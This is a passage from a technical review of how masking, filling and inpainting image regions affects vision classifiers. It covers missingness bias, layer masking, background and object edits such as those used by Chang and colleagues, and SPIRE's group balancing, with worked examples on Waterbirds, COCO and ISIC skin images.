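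Blanked regions can still bias transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans given to ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer. Its predictions shifted toward "healthy" even when the tumor was still visible. The shift persisted when they spared the central patches, where a tumor was most likely to be. Because these scans normally have a black background, the model may have treated the patches as empty space as well as unfamiliar input. In a clinic, this bias would lower sensitivity.

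They measure the bias by comparing the share of images in each class before masking, p(y), with the share afterwards, p′(y):

D = Σ p′(y) · log( p′(y) / p(y) )

The score is zero if the shares stay the same, so it misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of tumors called healthy and healthy scans called tumors. It also counts changes that occur because a patch hid the tumor.

### Layer masking

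Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to give convolutional networks something like token dropping without retraining. The method passes a mask through the network alongside the image, with 1 for visible positions and 0 for hidden ones.

Before each convolution, the method sets the hidden positions to zero and then fills a narrow band along the inside of the mask's edge. Each hidden position next to the visible area takes the average of its known neighbors, and the process repeats until the band is as wide as the filter. A filter that straddles the border then covers a smooth continuation instead of a sudden edge. After the convolution, the method updates the mask, counting an output as visible if at least one position in its window was visible. Discarding the outputs along the border would be stricter, but the visible area would then shrink at every layer and could soon vanish.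 Where two branches of the network meet, only positions visible in both stay visible. The last step averages over only the visible positions, so a small visible area does not produce a weak signal.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half of the 16 × 16 squares missing. Averaged over masking levels from 0 to 100% of the image, its accuracy was 57.7% with layer masking, 24.0% with a gray fill and 18.1% with a black one. The smooth band accounts for most of the gain. Across several mask shapes and orders of removal, layer masking averaged 56.0%, but only 45.0% when zeros replaced the band, close to the 44.0% for a gray fill. The artificial edge around a fill therefore seems to cause much of the loss in accuracy, which fits the calculation that a border can multiply the variance of an edge filter's output.

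The pattern of blanks also matters. With a gray fill, removing random squares did more harm than removing the most salient squares first (24.0% against 37.4%), although removing the salient squares hides the object sooner. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze. When SLIC segments were removed starting with the least salient, gray fill averaged 70.2% and layer masking 75.6%. A sticker is a single compact region, usually beside the mole, so this smaller gap is probably a better guide to the harm from painting over a sticker than the results for scattered squares.

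### Separating the mask's outline from its content

A mask that follows an object's outline can reveal what the object is. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi took images that the network classified correctly and masked the object exactly. They then cut the mask into four quarters, moved each to the opposite corner, and compared the network's accuracy under the two masks. The broken mask hides the same area with the same fill but lacks the outline. If the network relies on the outline, the intact mask should do surprisingly little harm compared with the broken one, so a small gap between the two accuracies is a sign that the network uses the shape.

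Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one, so by this measure it leaked the least. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap between the two accuracies was much smaller with black and gray fills than with layer masking. These objects have distinctive outlines and are often close to the color of the fill, so a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. The fill color can also mislead the network, which often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the fill was black.

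The test does not isolate shape completely. Moving the quarters exposes parts of the object, and a network less disrupted by the fill can make better use of those parts, which widens the gap regardless of the outline. Balasubramanian and Feizi assume that each fill does about the same harm in both layouts, which may not hold. The sunglasses are still good evidence that a network never trained on masks can identify a class from an outline. With a sticker, the risk is instead that a dark oval fill might look like a second mole.

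### Training on blanks

If blanked regions cause errors because they are unfamiliar, training on images with blanks should fix the problem. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with a random half of the squares missing from the training images and kept the other settings the same. Far more squares could then be removed before the ResNet's predictions changed. The transformer behaved much as before, since dropping tokens had already had little effect on its predictions.

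Balasubramanian and Feizi made a similar comparison between an ordinary ResNet-50 and three networks whose training had included gray fills. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent, averaged over all levels of masking with random squares.

| Network | Black fill | Gray fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.1 | 24.0 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained with gray fills | 65.1 | 72.3 | 60.5 |
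| MobileNet-v3, trained with gray fills | 27.2 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| EfficientNet, trained with gray fills | 25.2 | 66.1 | 56.1 |

Under the second training recipe, ResNet-50's score tripled for a gray fill but hardly changed for layer masking. The main change was evidently in how the network handled the fill, though the two recipes differed in other ways too. A network can also be familiar with one kind of fill but not others. MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet handled gray squares well but black ones badly.

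Retraining gave less consistent results on medical images. Sridhar and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with each patch blacked out at random half the time. The bias score fell to 0.0007 for brain scans but was still 0.027 for chest X-rays and 0.022 for breast tissue. By comparison, a two-class model whose "healthy" predictions rise from 50% to 60% of the total scores about 0.02. They also kept the original network fixed and trained only a linear correction to its output scores. With a separate correction for each level of masking, this often matched or beat retraining, which suggests that the black patches had shifted the scores without erasing information from the visible tissue.

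*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that training on images with varying amounts hidden also helps newer models. When more than 20% of the image was hidden, a CLIP model trained this way beat standard CLIP by only about 0.7%. The paper's own model, trained with masking and an additional image-generation objective, was more than 6.2 times as accurate as CLIP when over 80% was hidden. That ratio may look large partly because CLIP's accuracy is so low with that much of the image hidden.

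In all of this training, the blanks were placed at random, so they gave no clue to the class. Painting over the ISIC stickers makes gray just as familiar but puts it only in benign images, so a network can use the fill as a clue. Good performance on blanked images therefore does not prove that training on fills was harmless. Even training with random blanks did not remove all reliance on shape. The ResNet-50 trained with gray fills still seemed to use the mask's outline to identify sunglasses and megaliths.

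### Edited tests and unedited use

These experiments measure how a network reacts to an edited image. A classifier trained on images with the stickers painted over usually faces the reverse situation, because its training images are edited and the photographs in the clinic are not. A classifier that fails on gray patches might still diagnose ordinary photographs well. It is also possible for a classifier to handle gray patches easily because it has learned that gray means benign, which would not help it recognize a melanoma in an unedited photograph.

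Researchers also blank out regions to test whether a classifier depends on them, but missingness bias confounds the result. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tested ResNets and vision transformers on birds, chest X-rays and skin images by masking the eighth of each image that contributed most to a shortcut. Accuracy often held steady or improved, as hoped, but the paper's measure of bias rose for some datasets and models and fell for others. Masking the regions that mattered most for the real task hurt accuracy more than masking random regions did, except for the ResNet on skin images. In that case, the method may have picked the wrong regions, or the blanks themselves may have done most of the harm, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

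The method of removal can even change the conclusion about a single image. Kang and colleagues tested whether a transformer relied more on the object or on its surroundings in each of 4,375 ImageNet images, once by dropping tokens and once by adding noise to the pixels. The two methods disagreed on 20.5% to 40.5% of the images, depending on the network and the index.

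## Training experiments that compare fills

In 2021, Chang and colleagues trained the same architecture repeatedly on three datasets, using five fills for removed objects and four ways of altering backgrounds, to compare what a network learns from different fills.

### Two kinds of edited copy

The edited copies that Chang and colleagues added to the originals either lack the object and carry the label "not this class", or keep the object and its label but have a new background. With both kinds in use, the loss for a photograph x of class c is

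L = −log P(c | x) − log(1 − P(c | x_obj)) − log P(c | x_bg)

Here x_obj is the copy without the object, x_bg is the copy with the new background, and P(c | ·) is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The first and third terms reward confidence in the right class. The middle term rewards a low probability for "dog" when only the lawn is left.

Two other versions of the middle term did worse than the one above. The first pushed the network toward equal probabilities for all classes, because the network has no class for an empty background, but it was poor at reducing the reliance on backgrounds. The second pushed the network toward equal probabilities for every class except c.

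The two edits used different masks. To change a background in the first dataset, ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues followed the object's exact outline. To remove an object, they filled its whole bounding box, because a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. Labeling such a hole "not a dog" might teach the network to disregard the shape of a dog. A box still reveals whether the object was tall or wide, but it reveals much less than an outline does. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) tests whether networks identify individual jaguars by their surroundings. It avoids the same problem by inpainting the animal, since a blacked-out silhouette would help identify it.

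### Results on three datasets

Every network was a variant of ResNet-50, and every result is an average over three random seeds. Chang and colleagues used pretrained weights for Waterbirds, the second dataset, and trained from scratch on the other two.

ImageNet-9 sorts photographs into nine broad classes, with 5,045 training images in each. In its hardest test, Mixed-Next, every object appears on a background from the next class in the list, so the background always corresponds to the same wrong class. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The flipped test reverses every pairing. The third dataset comes from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The network must recognize 15 classes of animals at locations absent from its training data, and is scored by AUC, given here in percent.

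The table shows the mean of the three runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Training images | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Next (accuracy) | Waterbirds, flipped (accuracy) | Camera traps, new locations (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 47.5 (0.6) | 76.1 (0.4) | 70.2 (1.2) |
| Object removed, gray | 48.8 (0.3) | 81.9 (4.9) | 69.7 (2.5) |
| Object removed, noise | 49.3 (1.1) | 73.2 (1.2) | 70.8 (2.7) |
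| Object removed, shuffled pixels | 48.4 (0.5) | 71.7 (0.6) | 68.9 (1.5) |
| Object removed, tiles | 45.9 (0.1) | 81.6 (3.6) | 70.4 (2.8) |
| Object removed, GAN | 50.0 (0.4) | 85.6 (0.3) | 70.1 (2.1) |
| Background replaced, noise | 53.0 (2.5) | 80.7 (0.2) | 70.9 (1.6) |
| Background replaced, shuffled pixels | 53.3 (0.7) | 79.6 (0.5) | 70.8 (1.9) |
| Originals with explanation penalty | 48.5 (1.4) | 77.6 (0.9) | 72.2 (1.1) |

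Some of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The standard error of a gap between two three-run averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. On Waterbirds, the GAN fill's gain of 9.5 points is more than 30 times its standard error, so the choice of seeds is very unlikely to explain it. The gray fill's gain of 5.8 points is about twice its standard error, and with so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one time in five. The GAN fill's lead over gray and tiles on Waterbirds is uncertain for the same reason.

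On the camera-trap data, none of the object-removal fills differs from ordinary training by much more than one standard error. The explanation penalty alone gained 2.0 points, about two standard errors. Combining it with tile-filled copies raised the AUC to 74.0, a gain of about four standard errors and the best result on this test.

Two changes in rank between ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds exceed the spread over seeds. Shuffling the background did 3.3 points better than removing the object with the GAN fill on ImageNet-9, but 6.0 points worse on Waterbirds. Among the object-removal fills, shuffled pixels did 2.5 points better than tiles on ImageNet-9, but 9.9 points worse on Waterbirds.

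### Why the ranking changes

The poor result for tiles on ImageNet-9 probably comes from the test images. Their swapped backgrounds are tiled too, so they contain the same seams and repetitions as the fill. A network trained on tile-filled copies seems to learn that a lawn with tiling marks means "not a dog". If so, it should fall furthest behind ordinary training when a dog appears on a tiled background from another dog photograph, and it did. Its accuracy in that test was 58.8%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary training and 68.7% for the GAN fill. On Mixed-Next it was only 1.6 points behind ordinary training. On unedited photographs it was about as accurate as the ordinary network (81.9% against 82.0%), so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

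Waterbirds poses a different problem because it has only two classes, so "not a waterbird" means "landbird". The middle term of the loss therefore trains the network to predict "landbird" for a lake with the duck painted out. This reverses the shortcut instead of removing it, and a reversed shortcut raises accuracy on the flipped test. Two other results fit this explanation. The GAN fill lowered accuracy on the usual pairings from 98.4% to 95.2%. On the flipped images, it raised accuracy by 9.5 points, but its attribution maps overlapped the bird no better than those from ordinary training, scoring 48.4 against 48.8.

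The same reasoning may explain why noise and shuffled pixels did harm on Waterbirds. Both leave a conspicuous patch, so a network can apply the reversed rule when the patch is present and keep using the original rule elsewhere. Its accuracy on the usual pairings stayed at 98.1% with either fill. A GAN fill is harder to detect, so more of what the network learns from the edited copies carries over to ordinary pictures. The large spread for gray could mean that the network distinguished edited pictures from ordinary ones in some runs but not others, but three runs are too few to tell.

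The choice of fill hardly mattered at new camera locations. At familiar locations, the object-removal fills raised the average AUC from 82.1 to between 83.8 and 86.2, with tiles highest. Chang and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations exist even within one location because lighting and obstructions vary, and they also mention the small boxes and the small training set. The network has learned no particular rule for the background of a new location, so weakening its old rules may not help much there. Chang and colleagues also used the GAN without tuning it on camera-trap pictures.

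They conclude that object removal works best when the fill looks natural, but that performance varies by dataset and it is best to try every fill. Natural-looking fills are harder to produce when the object is large. *ForAug* (2025) compares two inpainting programs, LaMa and Attentive Eraser, and finds their results often almost indistinguishable. When the object takes up most of the picture, both produce repetitive or texture-like patterns.

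### Filling the background instead of the object

Only the background fills, which keep the label, correspond to painting over a confounder. Chang and colleagues used the GAN only to remove objects, so its good results do not show that a GAN is the best way to remove a sticker.

For backgrounds, they tested two ordinary fills, noise and shuffled pixels. These were practically tied on ImageNet-9 and the camera traps, and noise was 1.1 points ahead on Waterbirds. On the camera traps they also tried tiled backgrounds from other classes, which gave an AUC of 70.8, the same as shuffling. They did not test gray, blurred or GAN-filled backgrounds. The remaining method was an adversarial attack, which changes each background pixel by a limited amount chosen to mislead the network. It leaves much of the background visible, and it cut accuracy on flipped Waterbirds images to 69.3%.

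Only part of the gain from background fills comes from weaker shortcuts. Shuffling the background also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, where the background is a useful clue, from 82.0% to 83.5%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the extra pictures of each object. To measure reliance on the background more directly, they recorded how much the probability of the next class rose when a background from that class replaced the original. The rise was 10.1 percentage points with ordinary training, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with GAN-filled object removal. Shuffling had the best accuracy of any single edit but reduced reliance on the background only a little, perhaps because the original photographs stayed in the training set and their backgrounds still predicted the label.

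The explanation penalty had a similar mismatch between its measures. On Waterbirds, a strength of 1,000 focused the attribution maps on the bird more closely than any other setting in the comparison, with a score of 57.7 on flipped images, but accuracy on those images was 72.4%, lower than with ordinary training. This suggests that a network can focus on the right part of an image and still learn a poor rule from it. The penalty's best strength also varied by dataset, from 0.0001 on ImageNet-9 to 100 on the camera traps.

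In all of these experiments, the edited copies came from every class, so an edited image was no more likely to belong to one class than another. This condition is favorable for any fill, but it does not hold for the ISIC stickers, which appear only in benign images.

### Two shortcuts at once

Real photographs often contain more than one confounder. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) examined whether suppressing one shortcut makes a network rely more on another. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the middle of an urban or country scene, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The network must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The scene and the second object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch it in only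 0.25%.

An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix of backgrounds and second objects as its training data. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the second object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

Li and colleagues then trained the network with both of Chang's edits, using a gray box to remove the car in one copy and noise to replace its surroundings in the other. With a mismatched second object, accuracy was now 0.4 points higher than on the usual mix, so the network had essentially stopped using that shortcut. Accuracy was 16.0 points lower with a mismatched background and 19.4 points lower with both mismatched.

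The edits seem to have removed the second-object shortcut and left the background shortcut about as strong as before. Li and colleagues count the result as amplification because the background gap grew from 15.3 to 16.0 points, but that increase is too small to support the claim. The ordinary network's background gap varied between 14.6 and 15.4 points when they changed only which labels they used to decide when to stop training. It is unclear why the edits removed only one shortcut, since the noise covered the background and the second object alike.

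Other methods in the study did amplify a shortcut. One method gives extra weight to the group with the highest error. Given labels only for the second object, it doubled the background gap to 31.4 points. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, increased the gap to 45.0 points.

The paper's own method came closest to removing both shortcuts among the methods that did not use shortcut labels. It swaps backgrounds between classes in one set of image copies and second objects in another, then trains a separate output layer on each set. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was mismatched, 2.7 when the second object was mismatched, and 5.9 when both were. The extra output layers mean this is not an equal comparison of fills, but the result supports editing each confounder separately.

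### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The benefit of edited copies has held up in newer experiments. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, re-ran Chang's method on a pretrained ResNet-50 and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and background. They made Waterbirds harder by removing the 240 training images in which the background didn't match the type of bird. Ordinary training then scored 33.4%, and Chang's method scored 79.1%. On a synthetic set of vehicles, ordinary training scored 9.5% and Chang's method scored 87.5%.

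One method cuts out each object, fills the hole, and pastes a different object onto the completed background. It scored 92.2% on the harder version of Waterbirds. In a comparison of six fills, a GAN did best, but only by about 2 points of worst-group accuracy and 1 point of overall accuracy. Shuffled patches, shuffled pixels and the image's average color were close behind. Gaussian noise and using the same color for every image did worst.

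This small difference between fills makes sense given how they combined the pictures. They chose each background's class at random, regardless of the object they pasted onto it, so a badly filled hole looked artificial but carried no information about the new label. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) similarly balances the backgrounds in Waterbirds by giving every bird two inpainted water scenes and two land scenes.

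In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, the accuracy of the mask mattered more than the fill. Masks that covered slightly too much reduced worst-group accuracy only a little, but masks that covered too little left parts of the original bird in the background and caused a large drop. For a sticker, this favors a mask with a small margin, provided the margin does not reach the mole.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, applied Chang's fills only to a small, balanced set of images, ten per class. They used this set to train a second network that adjusts the classifier's output scores during training. They tested the method on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes have 10 or 100 times as many images as others. The table gives the error rates in percent.

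| Edit of the small set | CIFAR-10, 100:1 | CIFAR-10, 10:1 | CIFAR-100, 100:1 | CIFAR-100, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.86 | 10.24 | 54.23 | 38.79 |
| Object removed, gray | 19.25 | 10.05 | 52.88 | 37.47 |
| Object removed, shuffled pixels | 19.05 | 9.94 | 52.64 | 37.54 |
| Object removed, tiles | 19.67 | 9.89 | 52.97 | 37.69 |
| Object removed, GAN | 19.45 | 9.73 | 52.89 | 37.06 |
| Background replaced, noise | 18.34 | 9.78 | 52.31 | 37.13 |
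| Background replaced, shuffled pixels | 18.43 | 9.45 | 53.03 | 37.24 |

Every edit helped, but the object-removal fills were never more than 0.63 points apart, and the best fill was sometimes shuffled pixels and sometimes the GAN. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment three times but report no spread for these figures, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. Replacing the background usually worked better than removing the object. These datasets have no planted confounder, so a lower error rate is only indirect evidence that a shortcut has weakened.

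Noise did poorly in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, but it can be useful when a constant fill would let a network bypass the task. *PCaPaint* (2026) describes this problem in a diffusion model that learns to paint prostate tumors into scans. During training, the model receives a scan with added noise and a second copy with the tumor region filled in, and it has to predict the added noise. If the fill is a known constant, the model can subtract the second copy from the first to get a rough estimate of the noise without learning what a tumor looks like. A random fill with variance σ² adds an error proportional to σ² for every masked pixel, which makes the subtraction less accurate and pushes the model more toward learning the real task. This model is an inpainter, not a classifier, but here too the best fill depends on how the network could use it.

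Studies of object detectors give mixed results for inpainting. *Bg-Mix* (2026) removes objects from electron-microscope images to create new backgrounds for training. Averaged over the runs that used each option, inpainting raised the detection score by 1.2 points and setting the pixels to zero raised it by 1.1. Hard edges around the pasted objects did slightly better than blurred ones (1.1 against 0.8). In *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026), training with backgrounds painted by the diffusion model GLIDE gave worse detection performance than training without them. One fault was that GLIDE added unrequested objects. A different diffusion model, used with a more elaborate procedure, improved on the baseline.

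### Blur

Chang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Roder and Schweighofer did not test blur. The closest evidence comes from privacy research, which aims to hide people in training images while keeping the images useful. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) hid people in the training images of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and tested the network on unedited images. Blurring the people gave better results than all the other methods, including replacing them using a GAN or a diffusion model, and even better results than training on the original images.

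This result probably does not carry over to confounders. Such a network has to recognize people, among other things, so a fill that keeps some of their appearance preserves valid evidence. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023), for example, uses a blur with a standard deviation of 7 pixels, which would leave the general shape and colors of a large figure visible. Blurring a sticker found only in benign images would preserve the shortcut, because the sticker's color would remain.

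## Training experiments that vary which images are edited

In their comparisons of fills, Chang and colleagues gave every class edited copies. Other experiments vary which images are edited. Their standard example is a tennis-racket detector, a ResNet-18 that Plumb and colleagues trained on COCO photographs. About 3% of the photographs contain a racket, and 99% of those also contain a person. The detector found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with a person but only 41.2% in those without one, and all its false alarms were in photographs with people. When the researchers covered the people in photographs that also contained a racket, leaving the racket visible, the prediction changed 63% of the time.

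To keep the model from using the gray box as a new shortcut, a researcher also has to edit some pictures that end up without a racket, and decide how to choose them.

### Removing objects at random

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed one randomly chosen labeled object from a copy of each COCO training photograph. They cut the object out along a slightly widened outline, filled the hole with an inpainting network, and deleted the object from the picture's labels. They skipped objects that covered 30% or more of the picture because the network would have had to generate too much of the image. They then trained a classifier based on VGG-19 on the originals and the edited copies together.

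The study also tested a penalty for ordering errors, which occur when a copy of an image with the keyboard painted out gets a higher keyboard score than a copy that still has the keyboard but lacks another object, such as the monitor. The ordinary classifier made this error in 34% of cases, and in over 90% for computer mice, even though it recognized mice well on ordinary test images.

The first three columns of the table give mean average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every picture containing an object above every picture without it. UnRel is a collection of photographs of objects in unusual situations.

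| Training images | COCO, all | COCO, single object | UnRel | Ordering errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 34% |
| With random removal | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 32% |
| With random removal and penalty | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 25% |

Random removal helped most where objects appeared without the objects that usually accompany them. The penalty reduced ordering errors much further, but it did slightly worse than random removal alone on the unedited photographs. Ordering errors are measured on edited copies like those used in training, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar edits. However, when Shetty and colleagues withheld all single-object photographs from training, the penalty gave the best UnRel score (0.51, against 0.49 for random removal and 0.46 for ordinary training).

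In the second task, segmentation, removing randomly chosen objects lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, from 0.377 to 0.320. The random draw often picked beds, sofas or mountains, which the inpainter could not replace convincingly. Favoring small objects brought the overlap back to 0.379. The best result, 0.385, came from favoring objects that the network already segmented well and penalizing it for still predicting the removed object in the filled area. Leaving the holes unfilled lowered the overlap by only 0.004, so the choice of object mattered far more than the fill here.

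The gain was largest for sidewalks in street scenes without cars, the case that gave the paper its title, where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.46. With cars present, the sidewalk score fell from 0.67 to 0.65.

### Balancing the groups

Removing objects at random takes no account of how often the objects occurred together in the first place. Plumb and colleagues designed a method called SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair) that does. It sorts the training images into four groups: racket and person, racket only, person only, and neither. It then removes objects by covering them with gray boxes, or adds them by pasting them in from other photographs, until a person is no longer a clue to a racket. Its second goal is to have a racket in half of the images that carry any given trace of editing:

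P(racket | artifact) = 0.5

In SPIRE's example of 200 images, 100 have a person and 100 have a racket. Let p be the share of images with a person that also have a racket. At p = 0.9, 90 images have both objects and 90 have neither. SPIRE makes each possible edit to these images with probability (2p − 1)/(2p) ≈ 0.44, so each type of edit adds 40 copies to the original set. It covers the person in 40 copies of images with both objects and covers the racket in another 40. It pastes a racket into 40 copies of images with neither object and a person into another 40.

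The first four rows of the table are their counts, and the percentages follow from them.

| | p = 0.9: original | Random removal | SPIRE | p = 0.1: original | Random removal | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 | 10 | 190 | 90 |
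| Racket share with a person | 90% | 62% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Racket share without a person | 10% | 33% | 50% | 90% | 33% | 50% |
| Racket share where an object was removed | n/a | 41% | 50% | n/a | 3% | 0% |

At p = 0.9, random removal produces 110 edited copies. Of the 90 images with both objects, 45 lose the person and 45 lose the racket. The 20 images with one object lose it and join the group with neither. A racket therefore remains in 45 of the 110 copies (41%), so knowing that an image was edited helps very little in predicting the label. The shortcut is much weaker but still present, because a racket is nearly twice as likely with a person as without one (62% against 33%). By the measure used earlier for the gray stickers, the person's presence now carries about 0.06 bits of information about the racket, down from 0.53.

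At p = 0.1, rackets and people rarely appear together. Most images contain only one of the two, so removing it leaves neither. Only 5 of the 190 edited copies still have a racket, so traces of editing become a strong sign that an image has no racket.

SPIRE has the same weakness at p = 0.1. It must create extra images with both objects by pasting one into an image that already has the other, so all 80 images with a pasted object contain a racket. It must create extra images with neither by covering the only object present, so none of the 80 images with a gray box contains a racket. The groups are equal, but the gray box carries about 0.27 bits of information about the label, slightly more than the 0.24 bits from the trace of a random removal. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that the method can create new shortcuts in this case.

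Even at p = 0.9, the training set is balanced only as a whole. Among the unedited images, 90% of those with a person also contain a racket. Every edited copy contains exactly one of the two objects, so the edited copies with a person never contain a racket. A network that can recognize the edited copies could learn a separate, reversed rule for them, as may have happened with the conspicuous fills on Waterbirds. This may be one reason why SPIRE worked best when Plumb and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer. That layer adds up existing features, which can't easily express a rule that reverses whenever a gray box is present.

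### Rare objects and fixed labels

The 200-image example belongs to the first of three settings that Plumb and colleagues distinguish, in which an edit can change the label and both classes are equally common. In the second setting, an edit can change the label but the object is rare. Fully equal groups would then require huge numbers of edited images, so SPIRE asks only that a racket be equally likely with and without a person. It makes δ copies with the person covered and δ with the racket covered, both from images that have the two together. With COCO's rounded shares, 10,000 photographs would include 297 with both, 3 with only a racket, 5,103 with only a person and 4,597 with neither, which gives

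297 / (5,400 + δ) = (3 + δ) / (4,600 + δ)

so δ ≈ 252. About 5.3% of the images then contain a racket, whether or not there is a person. If two objects seldom appear together, SPIRE instead pastes the confounder into equal numbers of images with and without the main object.

The 0.5 target is harder to defend here because it makes the gray box informative. Half the images with a box now contain a racket, compared with about 5% of the whole set. Decoy edits that are equally common in both classes would avoid this. Plumb and colleagues considered matching the overall share but preferred 0.5, arguing that it actively discourages the model from relying on the box. They also did not intend to measure accuracy on images with boxes.

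In the third setting, no edit can change the label. Plumb and colleagues give the example of telling runways from streets, with airplanes as the confounder. Covering an airplane doesn't turn a runway into a street. SPIRE therefore covers the airplanes with gray boxes in a copy of every image that has them, and pastes airplanes into a copy of every image that has none. Airplanes then appear in half of the images of each class. But the boxes are exactly where the airplanes were, so, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge, they have the same correlation with the label that the airplanes originally had. Removing stickers from skin images also belongs to this setting.

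### Why they scored only unedited images

Plumb and colleagues measured accuracy on natural photographs in each of the four groups, so that a model could not score higher by detecting traces of the edit. Where a group was too small, they searched Google Images for more photographs. They combined the four accuracies to estimate performance on a balanced mix, in which the confounder does not help the model.

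They also report two gaps. The recall gap is the difference in accuracy between images with both objects and images with only the main one. For rackets, it was 45.4 points. The hallucination gap is the difference in accuracy between images with neither object and images with only the confounder. For rackets, it was 0.5 points, but photographs of people without rackets are so common that they accounted for roughly 40% of the detector's errors. A method can shrink either gap by lowering accuracy on the better group, so the gaps need to be read together with the balanced score.

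When natural images can't be collected, testing on images from a second generator is a partial substitute. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trains classifiers on X-rays altered by one generator and tests them on images from an independent generator. A classifier that has merely adapted to the first generator's edits should gain less on those test images.

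The apparent benefit can depend heavily on the type of test image. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that current models of five kinds still scored 5 to 11 points lower when objects appeared without their typical neighbors. Pasting objects into training images where they would seldom occur narrowed the gap by up to 1.6 points on natural COCO photographs and by up to 23.0 points on synthetic scenes. The two tests also differ in difficulty, because the synthetic scenes include pairs of objects that never occur together in COCO, such as a toaster and a giraffe.

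### What balancing achieved

For a controlled test, Plumb and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 COCO images in which p ranged from 0.025 to 0.975. They kept the 8 of 13 object pairs for which a stronger correlation clearly hurt the network. Averaged over eight trials per pair, SPIRE had the highest balanced accuracy when p was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and it generally shrank both gaps more than earlier methods. When p was 0.4 or 0.6, no method made much difference. Shetty and colleagues' method also shrank the gaps considerably, but it lowered balanced accuracy when p was below 0.9.

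Another comparison used gray boxes for both SPIRE and random removal, so the fill could not explain the result. SPIRE still had higher balanced accuracy and a smaller recall gap, while random removal did somewhat better on the hallucination gap. Because SPIRE also pastes objects into images, the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of which images are edited.

One experiment compared gray boxes with inpainting on a single pair, bottles and people, at p = 0.95. When only the last layer was retrained, balanced accuracy was 70.4% with gray boxes and 70.2% with inpainting. When the whole network was retrained, it was 69.4% and 68.2%. Neither difference is clear, given standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.7 points over eight trials. The masks also differed, with the gray fill covering the object's bounding box and the inpainting following its outline. Still, gray boxes worked about as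 well as inpainting when about half of the images with gray boxes contained the main object.

On the full COCO dataset, SPIRE checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. In some pairs, the presence of one object made the network less likely to detect the other, as a cat did for a tie. Correcting all 29 had a modest effect. Average precision on the balanced mix rose from 46.2% to 47.3%, the recall gap shrank by 14.2% of its original size, and the hallucination gap shrank by 28.1%. Precision on the ordinary mix fell from 64.1% to 63.7%. Without further training, the network also improved on UnRel, from 38.9% to 41.3%.

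The largest gain came in the third setting, despite the correlated gray boxes. For runways and streets, balanced average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2%, while precision on the original mix fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. The pasted airplanes probably explain much of the gain, because a street with an airplane contradicts the rule that an airplane means a runway. The network may also have learned that a gray box means a runway, but a test on unedited photographs would not show this.

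In the same setting, SPIRE raised balanced average precision on the ISIC skin images from 71.0% to 76.4%. There were too few unedited malignant images with stickers for testing, so Plumb and colleagues used edited ones, and they caution that this may have affected the result.

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses a simpler way of balancing, adding one copy of each training image with a background drawn evenly from the other classes. This worked well on Waterbirds but less well on harder tasks. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) generates whole new pictures, such as a skateboard without a person, because local edits often look implausible. These pictures have no mask that could leak information, but if they all contain skateboards, any trace of the generator becomes a clue to the label.

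### Masking every image

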